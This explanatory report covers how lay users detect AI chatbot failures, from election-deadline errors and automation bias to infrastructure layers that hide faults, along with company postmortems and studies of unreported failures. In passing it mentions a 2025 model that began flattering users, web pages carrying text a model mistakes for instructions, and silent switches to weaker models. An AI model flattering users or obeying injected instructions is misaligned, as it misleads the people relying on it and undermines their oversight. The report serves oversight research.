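# How well lay users can oversee deployed AI systems, and where failures become visible

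## What it takes for a lay user to catch a failure

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Much of the research on oversight is about people who do this as part of their job, such as radiologists who review a program's reading of a scan or pilots who supervise an autopilot. With chatbots, much of this work falls to users who never agreed to do it, because the person reading a wrong answer is often the only one in a position to notice the mistake. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey that found about half of American adults use chatbots.

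In one test that NPR saw, Anthropic's chatbot Claude was asked when Michigan's 4th congressional district votes in 2026, and how to vote. It gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have lost the chance to register. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a similar case from Pennsylvania, in which Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the last day to request a mail-in ballot, a week after the true deadline. Tim Chambers, whose firm tested seven chatbots on voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, told NPR that chatbots deliver answers in a "very authoritative, very convincing way". In the firm's data for October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter.

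The voter in these cases is a lay user, someone who uses an AI system without training in programming or machine learning. The voter uses a deployed system, meaning the whole product, including the model, the provider's hidden instructions, the tools, the software that serves it all and the interface. The difference between model and product mattered when Anthropic objected that the researchers had sent some of their questions through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers answered that their own comparison with the web version had given similar results. A failure is any departure from what the user asked for or could reasonably expect, whether or not anyone notices, so the Michigan date was a failure as soon as it appeared on the screen.

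A lay user may still be an expert in the task at hand. If a chatbot gives the wrong date, a county election clerk who can't code would probably notice, while a software engineer who moved to Michigan last month might well copy it into a calendar. General knowledge is little help because, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains, the rules differ across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election cycle. Among professional overseers, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes domain experts, who have the background to judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Task expertise mostly helps a person notice an error, while technical expertise helps more with finding the cause and knowing which checks are worth little. For instance, asking the same chatbot whether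 it is sure may only bring back the same outdated source.

### From the failure to its correction

Several things must happen for the Michigan voter to register on time. There must be some sign that the date is wrong, such as a warning beside the answer or a link to an official page with a different date. The voter must notice the sign and work out roughly what went wrong, because that determines what to do next. Someone who suspects a one-off mistake may simply ask again, while someone who suspects an outdated source will call the county clerk. Finally, the voter must be able to correct the date, report the error or stop using the chatbot for this purpose.

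*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence for the professional oversight that European law requires for high-risk systems. In its account, an overseer can monitor a system only if cues are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. The paper also argues that oversight does not arise incidentally and that organisations have to designate and train overseers. Lay users have had no such preparation, and the cues the paper lists, such as system logs, valid confidence estimates and alerts for anomalous behaviour, rarely appear in a chatbot window.

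*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adopts a stricter test from philosophical work on oversight, under which an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing what one needs to know), self-control and fitting intentions. The voter partly meets this test, since they want the right date and are free to ignore the chatbot. They mainly lack epistemic access, along with any power over the system, which will keep giving the same date to other people.

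How hard a failure is to notice can also differ greatly from how hard it is to repair. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a method for spotting harms before anyone builds a system, rates the ease of detecting an error separately from the effort of mitigating it. An irrelevant film recommendation is easy to notice, and the viewer can scroll past it. The Michigan date is hard to notice. Correcting it takes a few minutes before the real deadline, but afterwards there may be no remedy.

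The number of failures counted depends on whether one counts those that are signalled, noticed or reported. A signalled failure is one that the system marks at the interface, with an error message or a failed check, while a silent failure looks like a success to the user. A noticed failure is one that the user recognises, and a reported failure is one that the user also makes known, in the conversation or elsewhere. Reported failures are therefore a subset of noticed ones, and possibly a small one. For example, a voter who spots a wrong date, finds the right one on the county's website and closes the window leaves a record of an apparently successful conversation. Signalled failures only partly overlap with noticed and reported ones, because people overlook warnings and also find faults that no warning marked. A provider's count of complaints and a laboratory's count of recognised errors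 therefore measure different things, and neither gives the total number of failures.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the compulsory automatic check. Participants made at least one further check in 65 of the 71 attempts at these tasks, but only 40 attempts included a check aimed at the task's requirements. This drop of 25 attempts was the largest at any step. In 35 attempts the participant had evidence that exposed the defect, but participants recognised it in only 30 of these, and 26 of those ended in a repair. Two more repairs came about by other routes, for a total of 28 out of 71 (39%).

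All 36 participants knew at least basic Python, so these results don't measure lay users directly. The six beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. This difference is not enough to predict how people who cannot program at all would do, because in a coding task the subject matter and the technology are the same thing, so the effects of the two kinds of expertise cannot be separated. The order of the steps does carry over to lay users, as does the difference between looking busy and effective oversight, which is checking that finds the failure and leads to its correction.

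### Hits, false alarms and confidence

A user who doubts every answer will catch every error but get no use out of the system. Any measure of oversight therefore has to count mistaken doubts as well as justified ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task, using a theory from psychology about decisions based on noisy evidence. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the user doubts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the user doubts.

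Suppose a user receives 200 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The user doubts 8 of the wrong answers (a hit rate of 40%) and 9 of the 180 correct ones (a false-alarm rate of 5%). The user accepts the other 183, of which 12 are wrong. Checking has therefore lowered the share of wrong answers from 10% to 6.6%, a reduction of about a third. Of the 17 answers the user doubted, 8 were wrong, or nearly half.

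The percentage of correct verdicts would hide all this. The user judged 179 of the 200 answers correctly (8 wrong ones doubted, 171 correct ones accepted), or 89.5%. Someone who never doubted anything would have scored 90%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, makes the point with a memory test on faces. One person has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, another 98% and 50%. Average accuracy is 84% for the first and 74% for the second, yet both can tell old faces from new about equally well; the second is just much readier to call a face old. The theory separates the two things. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two kinds of case in the mind of the person judging, in standard deviations:

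d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Both people in Wixted's example have a d′ of about 2. The chatbot user above has −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.4. The other component is the criterion, the amount of suspicion a person needs before calling something wrong, and it moves with instructions, incentives and time pressure.

Measured hit and false-alarm rates can be much closer together than in the invented example. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which people chose manoeuvres with advice from an automated aid. Participants followed the advice in 75.3% of cases when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. If not following the advice counts as doubting it, they doubted 43.4% of wrong advice (hits) and 24.7% of right advice (false alarms), which gives a d′ of roughly 0.5 when calculated from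 the group averages. Participants could tell wrong advice from right to some extent, but only eight trials contained an error, and the aid was not a chatbot.

Measuring these rates requires knowing which answers were wrong and showing people both right and wrong answers. If a study shows people only wrong answers, researchers cannot tell whether someone who flags them is good at spotting errors or distrusts answers in general. Ordinary chat logs do not record which answers were wrong, so most hit rates come from experiments in which researchers planted the errors.

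A third measure is calibration, which compares how sure users feel with how often they are right. If a user is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers they feel 90% sure about are right. In the invented example, 171 of the 183 accepted answers (93.4%) are right, so a user who felt 99% sure of them would be overconfident. In the coding experiment, confidence hardly dropped when something was wrong. Participants who had missed the silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases, and average confidence in the first round was 4.12 for failed tasks and 4.30 for successful ones. Dissanayake and colleagues found time on the task a better indicator, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

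### When errors become rare

Chatbots' answers to election questions can improve. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, a nonprofit that tested election answers in American swing states found factual errors in 6.9% of responses from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT in 2025, and none in follow-up tests in three states in 2026. The October figures that NPR reported are much worse, with Claude giving wrong or outdated answers to voting questions about one time in three and ChatGPT about one time in ten. The two sets of tests used different questions, and a voter can't tell which error rate applies to the answer on the screen.

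A lower error rate can make users less likely to catch the errors that remain. If the 20 wrong answers from the example were spread over 2,000 answers instead of 200, a user who behaved exactly as before would still have a hit rate of 40%. But the same 5% false-alarm rate would now produce 99 mistaken doubts, and only about one doubt in thirteen would be justified. Most people would start to doubt less. If this user cut false alarms to 1% with the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, the hit rate would fall to about 17.5% under the theory.

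| | 200 answers | 2,000 answers, same habits | 2,000 answers, fewer doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers doubted | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | about 3.5 of 20 |
| Correct answers doubted | 9 of 180 | 99 of 1,980 | about 20 of 1,980 |
| Doubts that are justified | 47% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 6.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The user in the last column is far safer overall than the one in the first, and checking less is reasonable because checking takes time. But each error is much more likely to get through, and a low average doesn't reduce the harm if that error concerns a registration deadline or a drug dose.

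Experiments suggest that when the thing people are looking for is rare, they answer "nothing there" more often and miss more of the few cases that exist. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a paper on people who label data such as images of blood cells, adds that the effect is a systematic bias, so several people working under the same conditions can make the same errors. A second reader who has seen the same long run of good answers may therefore add less protection than one would hope.

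A single correct answer may be enough to make users less likely to catch the next failure. In the coding experiment, participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Automation bias and complacency

Engineers and psychologists encountered this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when designers automate everything they can and leave a person to watch over the rest. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not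 solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She saw a deeper difficulty in expecting operators to judge whether the automatic control is working properly when it was installed because it does the job better than they do.

Parasuraman and Riley later distinguished misuse, or relying on automation too much, from disuse, or relying on it too little. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises later work by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes misuse to two related causes, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output as correct, possibly because that takes the least mental effort. Complacency is monitoring the system less closely than the situation requires, which worsens the joint performance of person and machine. In the measures above, misuse shows up as a low hit rate and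 disuse as a high false-alarm rate.

The evidence links complacency to reliable systems in particular. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews a study that varied the reliability of the automation. People detected more failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The same review finds complacency in experts as well as novices, which suggests that technical training would not be enough to protect a user. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research overall as mixed and cites cases in which operators did catch the system's errors.

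Bainbridge is often cited, but how much of this applies to someone asking a chatbot about a deadline is less clear than those citations suggest. Her operators sat through long shifts monitoring a process that mostly ran itself. A chatbot user reads the answer within seconds, so the half-hour limit on attention has little bearing. Bainbridge also argued that a person monitoring a complex process must know what correct behaviour would look like, which takes special training or special displays. This deeper difficulty applies more strongly to the voter, who asked about the deadline because they did not know it.

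Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" notes that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees no trend until it is beyond control. A complete breakdown is relatively easy to identify. The paper advises designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

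## How the layers of a system hide failures from its users

A chatbot has many more parts between the user and the computation than the automatic controls Bainbridge described, and several of these parts compensate for faults as those controls did. Each part is a layer, meaning it passes results upward and hides how it produced them. Engineers build software this way so that someone writing a calendar app doesn't also have to manage the memory chips it runs on. But a layer that hides how it works can also hide that something went wrong.

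### The path of one request

Suppose the Michigan voter asks an assistant to look up the registration deadline and put it in a calendar. The request first reaches the application, the web page or phone app with the text box. The application combines the message, the earlier conversation and any stored information about the user into one text, and the model works only from that text. If the application leaves out the message in which the voter mentioned moving to Michigan last month, the voter sees a fluent answer to a slightly different question. The application can also include stored information that is misleading. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that a passing remark saved in one session may return in a later one as if it were established knowledge. The assistant might go on using an address the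 voter has left, and the voter would see the deadline but not the address used to find it.

The application also adds hidden instructions from the provider, often called a system prompt, which set the tone, the length of answers and the use of tools. If these instructions ask for short answers, the model could leave out that the online and postal deadlines differ, and the voter would see no sign that anything was missing.

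A company that builds its product on other companies' models often sends the text through a gateway, a program that distributes requests among several model providers and enforces limits. The voter sees an error message or a long wait if the gateway loses its connection, but if it attaches the wrong conversation history, the voter gets an ordinary-looking answer that doesn't quite fit the question.

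A router may then choose which model answers. According to Fortune (2025), GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of models, some built for speed and others for longer reasoning, with a router that chose among them. If the router misclassifies a hard question as easy, the voter gets a quick, weaker answer under the same product name.

The model can state a wrong date in a confident sentence. An update can also change its behaviour in general, as when a 2025 version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users. For this request the model also needs web search and calendar access. The search may return last year's page, and the link beside the answer then makes the wrong date look checked. Kasneci and Kasneci call it legitimacy laundering when retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages don't support. A web page can also contain text that the model mistakes for instructions. If the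 calendar rejects the entry, the voter learns of it only if the model reports the error.

A model's answer travels back in small pieces, which the software along the way has to put in order. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in this step of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. When a model called two tools at once, the gateway gave every piece the same number, so the receiving program joined the instructions for both tools into one unreadable string and saved it in the conversation. The error appeared only with the next message, and it led developers to look for a network fault. A lay user would probably have blamed the message they had just typed.

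Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide an AI system into 11 layers. The lowest four are hardware, power, system software (such as operating systems and drivers) and the libraries that engineers use to build and run models. A power cut or a driver crash usually stops the service, and the voter sees an error page, but other faults leave the service running. Cosmic radiation or electrical interference can flip a bit in memory. If that bit belongs to the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the model may make systematic errors, which in a chat window would look like any other wrong answers. Lin and Zhang give the example of corrupted memory in hospital processors that distorts the analysis of MRI scans, though they don't estimate how often this happens.

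### How a warning gets lost

The simplest way for a layer to hide an error is to try again. If each attempt independently fails one time in ten, three attempts in a row will all fail only one time in a thousand. The user notices a short delay at most. Where trying again doesn't help, many systems use a fallback, which is a substitute model, answer or route that takes over when the first choice fails or is blocked.

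Retries can make a failure worse when many programs retry at the same time. Pandey and Singh ran 100 agents at once against a simulated provider that failed briefly. All 100 waited the same fixed interval before trying again, so each wave of retries pushed the provider over its limit. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. Engineers call this a retry storm, and they can prevent it by making each program wait for a random time that increases with each attempt. Customers of a service built on such agents would see errors, and its operator could also pay for the failed requests, because providers charge for text generated before a request breaks off.

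Software can also hide an error by checking the wrong thing. Web servers attach a numeric status code to every reply, and 200 means the server handled the request normally, whether or not the content is right. According to Anthropic's developer guide to fallbacks for its Claude Fable 5 model, a request blocked by the safety filter also returns code 200, and a separate field marks it as a refusal. An application that checks only the status code would count the refusal as a normal answer.

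Pandey and Singh base their classification of failures on this gap. They sort failures by the layer where they start (network, streaming, conversation state, model behaviour, or cost and limits) and by whether they are loud or silent. A loud failure triggers standard monitoring, for example through an error code or a crash. A silent one returns the success code 200 and passes every health check even though the content is damaged. These terms describe what engineers can see, which may differ from what users see. Users may not notice an outage that triggers the provider's alarms if a fallback keeps the service running, and they can easily notice a garbled sentence that the monitoring misses.

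The main example of a silent failure is a lost conversation turn. This can happen when two requests from the same conversation arrive almost together. Two processes each read the stored history of ten messages, add one message and wait for the model. The faster process saves its eleven messages. The slower one then overwrites them with its own eleven, which don't include the message the faster process added, so that message is lost. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes last.

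In Pandey and Singh's tests, the software kept the histories of all conversations in one shared store, so fragments of one conversation ended up in others. With 5 conversations running at once, the system almost always preserved the context of a conversation when it switched to a substitute provider. With 100, it did so only about 28% of the time. Every request still returned code 200, which signals success, and the researchers found the fault only because they were measuring whether the conversations stayed coherent. A user would have seen the chatbot lose track of earlier messages or answer a question the user hadn't asked.

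*Failure Atlas* provides little evidence of how common such faults are. It catalogues five failures, two of them silent. The retry storm and the lost turns occurred in Pandey and Singh's own test software, and the other three come from LiteLLM's public bug reports. Both authors work for Metriqual, a company in the field, and they recommend the kind of monitoring that their own benchmark performs. Two cases cannot establish their claim that the most serious failures are mostly silent, though they reasonably point out that bug reports undercount silent failures. They also found no report about model behaviour specific enough to include, despite widespread complaints that various models had got worse.

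A system can hide a change from the user even when every layer works as intended. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it began sending requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, if its filters flagged them as possible hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the filters sometimes flag legitimate work. At first, only a test version of the command-line program showed a notice when this happened, and notices in other versions were due within days. Until then, people using those versions could receive an answer from the older model without knowing it.

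Anthropic's chat app handles the same situation more openly. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model answers instead, and according to Anthropic's help page, the app shows a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. Switches were harder to notice in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded switches away from Claude Fable 5 in a separate log entry and not in the text of the answer, so people testing the model had to search the logs to find out which model they were scoring.

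Summaries can hide a problem by replacing the record that would reveal it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session nearly fills the window, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has the model summarise the conversation, clears the original from the window and continues from the summary. This lets people keep working without starting again, but OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports tests confirming that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose, some of them summaries of earlier summaries. If the voter wrote "I think I'm registered, but I'm not sure", the first summary might record that the voter is registered, and a second summary, based on the first, could not restore the doubt. Kasneci and Kasneci call this kind of loss uncertainty laundering. The voter may still be able to scroll up and read the original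 message, so they are less likely to suspect that the model no longer has it.

### How many warnings reach the screen

These losses compound across layers. Suppose, for illustration, that an error signal has a 70% chance of surviving each layer above it, independently of the other layers. The signal from a fault four layers down would then reach the screen about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

The other 76% can include faults that a layer repaired before dropping the warning, so not all of them are silent failures. Suppose each layer passes on 70 of every 100 warnings it receives, drops 20 because a retry or correction has fixed the fault, and loses 10 although the fault remains. Suppose also that no later layer repairs a fault whose warning is gone. For 100 faults, the result is as follows.

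| Layers passed | Faults still marked | Faults repaired | Faults neither marked nor repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 49 | 34 | 17 |
| 3 | 34 | 44 | 22 |
| 4 | 24 | 51 | 25 |

Four layers remove about half of the faults, which is a large benefit to the user, but about half of the 49 that remain look like success, compared with one in eight of those left after the first layer. Real layers are not independent and don't all behave alike. If one layer turns every error into code 200, no unrepaired fault from below it reaches the screen with its original warning, however well the other layers work.

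### What companies found when users complained

Providers rarely publish enough to trace a real fault through the layers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an exception. It describes how three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude made its answers worse in August and early September 2025.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one person could have a whole session go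 badly while a colleague noticed nothing.

Another bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that should almost never have appeared. This put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. Anyone could notice the foreign characters, but the syntax errors were obvious only to people who could program.

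The remaining bug was older. To write the next token, Claude's software ranks the candidates by probability. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that it sometimes dropped the most probable candidate, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround. The removal exposed a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The workaround had hidden this fault even from the engineers for about eight months. Once it was exposed, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

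Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and started an investigation only late in the month. The reports contradicted each other and pointed to no single cause. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the model itself helped hide the fault. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. On 9 September, five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) attributed the problem to bugs affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Readers could not check whether their own conversations were affected.

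The router failure at the launch of GPT-5 was much shorter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 8 August 2025 that the automatic switch between models had broken the day before and was down for part of the day, so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that he was responding to users' complaints in posts on X and in a question-and-answer session on Reddit.

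These users had noticed a failure but had little chance of working out its cause. The model was new to them, and its variants shared one name. Some users also evidently missed the older GPT-4o, as Altman promised to let paying users go back to it. A disappointing answer could therefore come from a weak model, a broken router or a change of style. Altman gave no figure for the share of answers affected, but he promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to request longer reasoning manually.

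In spring 2026 Claude Code's users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. These changes also affected Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. One, made on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Another, made on 16 April, added a hidden instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25.

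The third change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude carried on with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. The bug resembles the lost turns in *Failure Atlas*, but it affected paying customers.

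Code reviews by people and by software missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test and trial use by Anthropic's staff. InfoQ (2026) notes that staff and the public were using different versions of the program. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

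The word limit had also passed several weeks of internal testing. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. No individual could have detected a change that small from experience. If an agent normally succeeds at about 70 of 100 tasks, a 3% drop means 67 or 68 successes, while chance alone typically moves the count by four or five.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, was able to measure changes in Claude's behaviour. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The symptoms she reported closely match those in the postmortem, although it doesn't confirm every claim in her report. A lay user could have noticed the forgetfulness but could hardly have done this analysis.

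The scale of users' complaints doesn't always match the size of the fault behind them. After Codex users reported declining quality in autumn 2025, OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week. The team found no single large cause. It found that results were slightly worse on some older hardware, which OpenAI then removed, and that repeated summaries also had an effect. Another bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also begun to use Codex with more complicated setups. Some users may have been right about their own sessions but wrong to think that the product was getting steadily worse overall.

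Much of the detailed evidence in these accounts comes from programmers, who can see that something is wrong when their code doesn't run. Someone who uses Claude to draft letters has no equivalent test. All four accounts also began with complaints, so they omit faults nobody complained about.

### When a breakdown stays invisible

Older work argues that people notice infrastructure mainly when it breaks. Winograd and Flores, in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), built on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's example of a hammer, which a carpenter hardly notices until it slips or breaks. Star and Ruhleder (1996), who studied a shared computer system for biologists, listed becoming visible upon breakdown among the defining features of infrastructure.

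This account fits an obvious failure such as a lost gateway connection, which shows the voter that the chatbot depends on a distant computer. It also fits the Thai words in Claude's answers, which briefly exposed a step in text generation that users normally never see.

In most silent failures, however, the tool stops doing its job without interrupting the user. Unlike a carpenter with a broken hammer, the voter can still complete the task with the wrong date. The breakdown comes weeks later, when the clerk finds no valid registration, and by then little connects it to a chatbot's web search. Users also need some idea of how the tool normally works to recognise a breakdown, and someone who first tried Claude on 31 August 2025 had no better session to compare theirs with.

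Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that such failures also persist because organisations rarely adopt a system on a large scale if it looks broken, so the systems in wide use tend to be those whose failures resemble normal operation. They give no measurements to support this, but the claim fits the finding that people become more complacent when automation is reliable.

### What layers protect users from

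Layers are also meant to hide faults. Lin and Zhang list backup processors and error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs flipped bits, among the established protections against hardware failure. A voter who asks about a deadline does not need to know about each repaired bit. The same applies to retries. With the one-in-ten failure rate assumed earlier, 1,000 requests would produce about 111 failed attempts (100 on the first try, 10 on the second and 1 on the third), but only one request would fail all three attempts. If the interface showed a warning for every failed attempt, users would soon stop reading the warnings.

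Technical details can also worry people needlessly. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI found that its software had been adding two extra line breaks to the text sent to the model, but further analysis showed no effect on performance. Specialists were needed to establish this, and a user who saw the line breaks could easily have blamed them for a bad answer.

Even relevant information may not change what most users do. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting in Claude Code and explained the change in a message inside the tool. After complaints, it added notices at startup and a visible control, but most users still kept the new default. Some may have preferred the faster answers, though the company eventually reversed the change.

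Hiding a failure is most justified when a layer has repaired it, and much less so when the layer has substituted a worse result, because the user then bears the consequences and could often respond, such as by switching models or checking the answer elsewhere. Users need no technical knowledge to understand a label naming the substitute model, and the software that makes the switch already has that name.

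Software cannot warn users about faults it has not detected, such as overwriting part of a conversation without registering the loss. These faults are found by testing the system's answers or through users' reports that something seems wrong. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run these tests continuously on its live systems. In 2026, it said that users' reports, some with reproducible examples, had again allowed it to find and fix problems.

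## Whether users notice wrong answers in conversation

Complaints led Anthropic and OpenAI to faults in their products, but complaints reveal only the failures that people choose to report. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the unreported ones. They took 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their conversations be published without identifying details.

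Potts and Sudhof found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. Users openly reacted to the problem in 12% of these. In 79% they gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, which the paper calls an invisible failure. In the other 9% users reacted to some problems but not to others.

### What the conversation logs can show

Checking a single conversation thoroughly can take extensive research, so AI models did the classification. Three models first tagged each turn with signals from a list of 63. Fifty describe the AI's side of the conversation, such as a factual error or false confidence, and 13 describe the user's, such as a correction or frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short report of the tags, without the conversation, to classify whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

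Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it made two models agree more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in 94% of cases when they worked from the report and 86% when they worked from the conversation. But two readers of the same report will tend to agree even if the report is wrong. On whether an answer contained a factual error, the models agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper gives no comparable figure for agreement between models and people, so the total of 62,557 is a fairly rough estimate.

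The most common type of invisible failure is the "walkaway", in which the AI doesn't meet the user's need and the user stops writing. In a "silent mismatch", the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, but the answer is plausible enough that the user doesn't remark on it. The Michigan voter might ask how to update a registration after moving and get competent instructions for registering for the first time. In a "confidence trap", the AI gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it. The voter might thank Claude for the wrong date, for example. One conversation can belong to several types, and each of these three was more common than visible failures. Rarer types include loops in which the AI repeats itself despite the user's corrections.

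The pattern also varies by subject. Silent mismatches are closely associated with creative writing, and confidence traps with factual subjects. Visible failures are most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to the number of experts in that field and how easily they can verify code. A lay user who asks for a small program benefits only from the ease of checking, since anyone can see that a program doesn't start. The statistic used for these comparisons can exaggerate small differences, and the subjects differ less in plain percentages.

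The 79% figure covers failures that users did not report, and a log can't show how many of these they noticed. The voter who quietly corrects a wrong date would count as an invisible failure, probably a walkaway. The paper does not consistently separate unreported failures from unnoticed ones. The main text defines invisible failures by the lack of any overt indication from the user, but the instructions for the annotating model define them as cases where the user "did not catch it or react to it" and leaves with a false sense of success.

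The length of the conversations matters too. In 63% of the sample the user wrote only one message, so there was no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. Potts and Sudhof deny that single-message conversations account for most invisible failures, but their percentages imply that they do. Suppose that every failure in a single-message conversation was invisible, and let s be the share of all failures that occurred in such conversations. Then

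s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.79

which gives s = 0.58. Single-message conversations would then account for 0.58 of the 0.79, or 73% of all invisible failures. If some of their failures were visible after all, s would have to be larger and the result would be higher still. Much of the headline figure therefore reflects how many people ask one question and leave.

The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To estimate how newer models would do, Potts and Sudhof had four of these models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the same messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have reacted to them. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged its own answers. Potts and Sudhof both work for the company Bigspin AI and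 recommend their classification to developers for monitoring products.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

An experiment can test questions that the logs do not settle. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 1,298 UK adults, divided into groups that resembled the national population. Each participant read up to two of ten descriptions of an illness, written as if it were their own. They chose one of five courses of action, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

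Three groups had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When given the case descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

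The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% arose in two steps. First, the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. This step had little to do with noticing errors. A person without medical training may not know which symptoms matter, whereas the models working alone received a doctor's full description.

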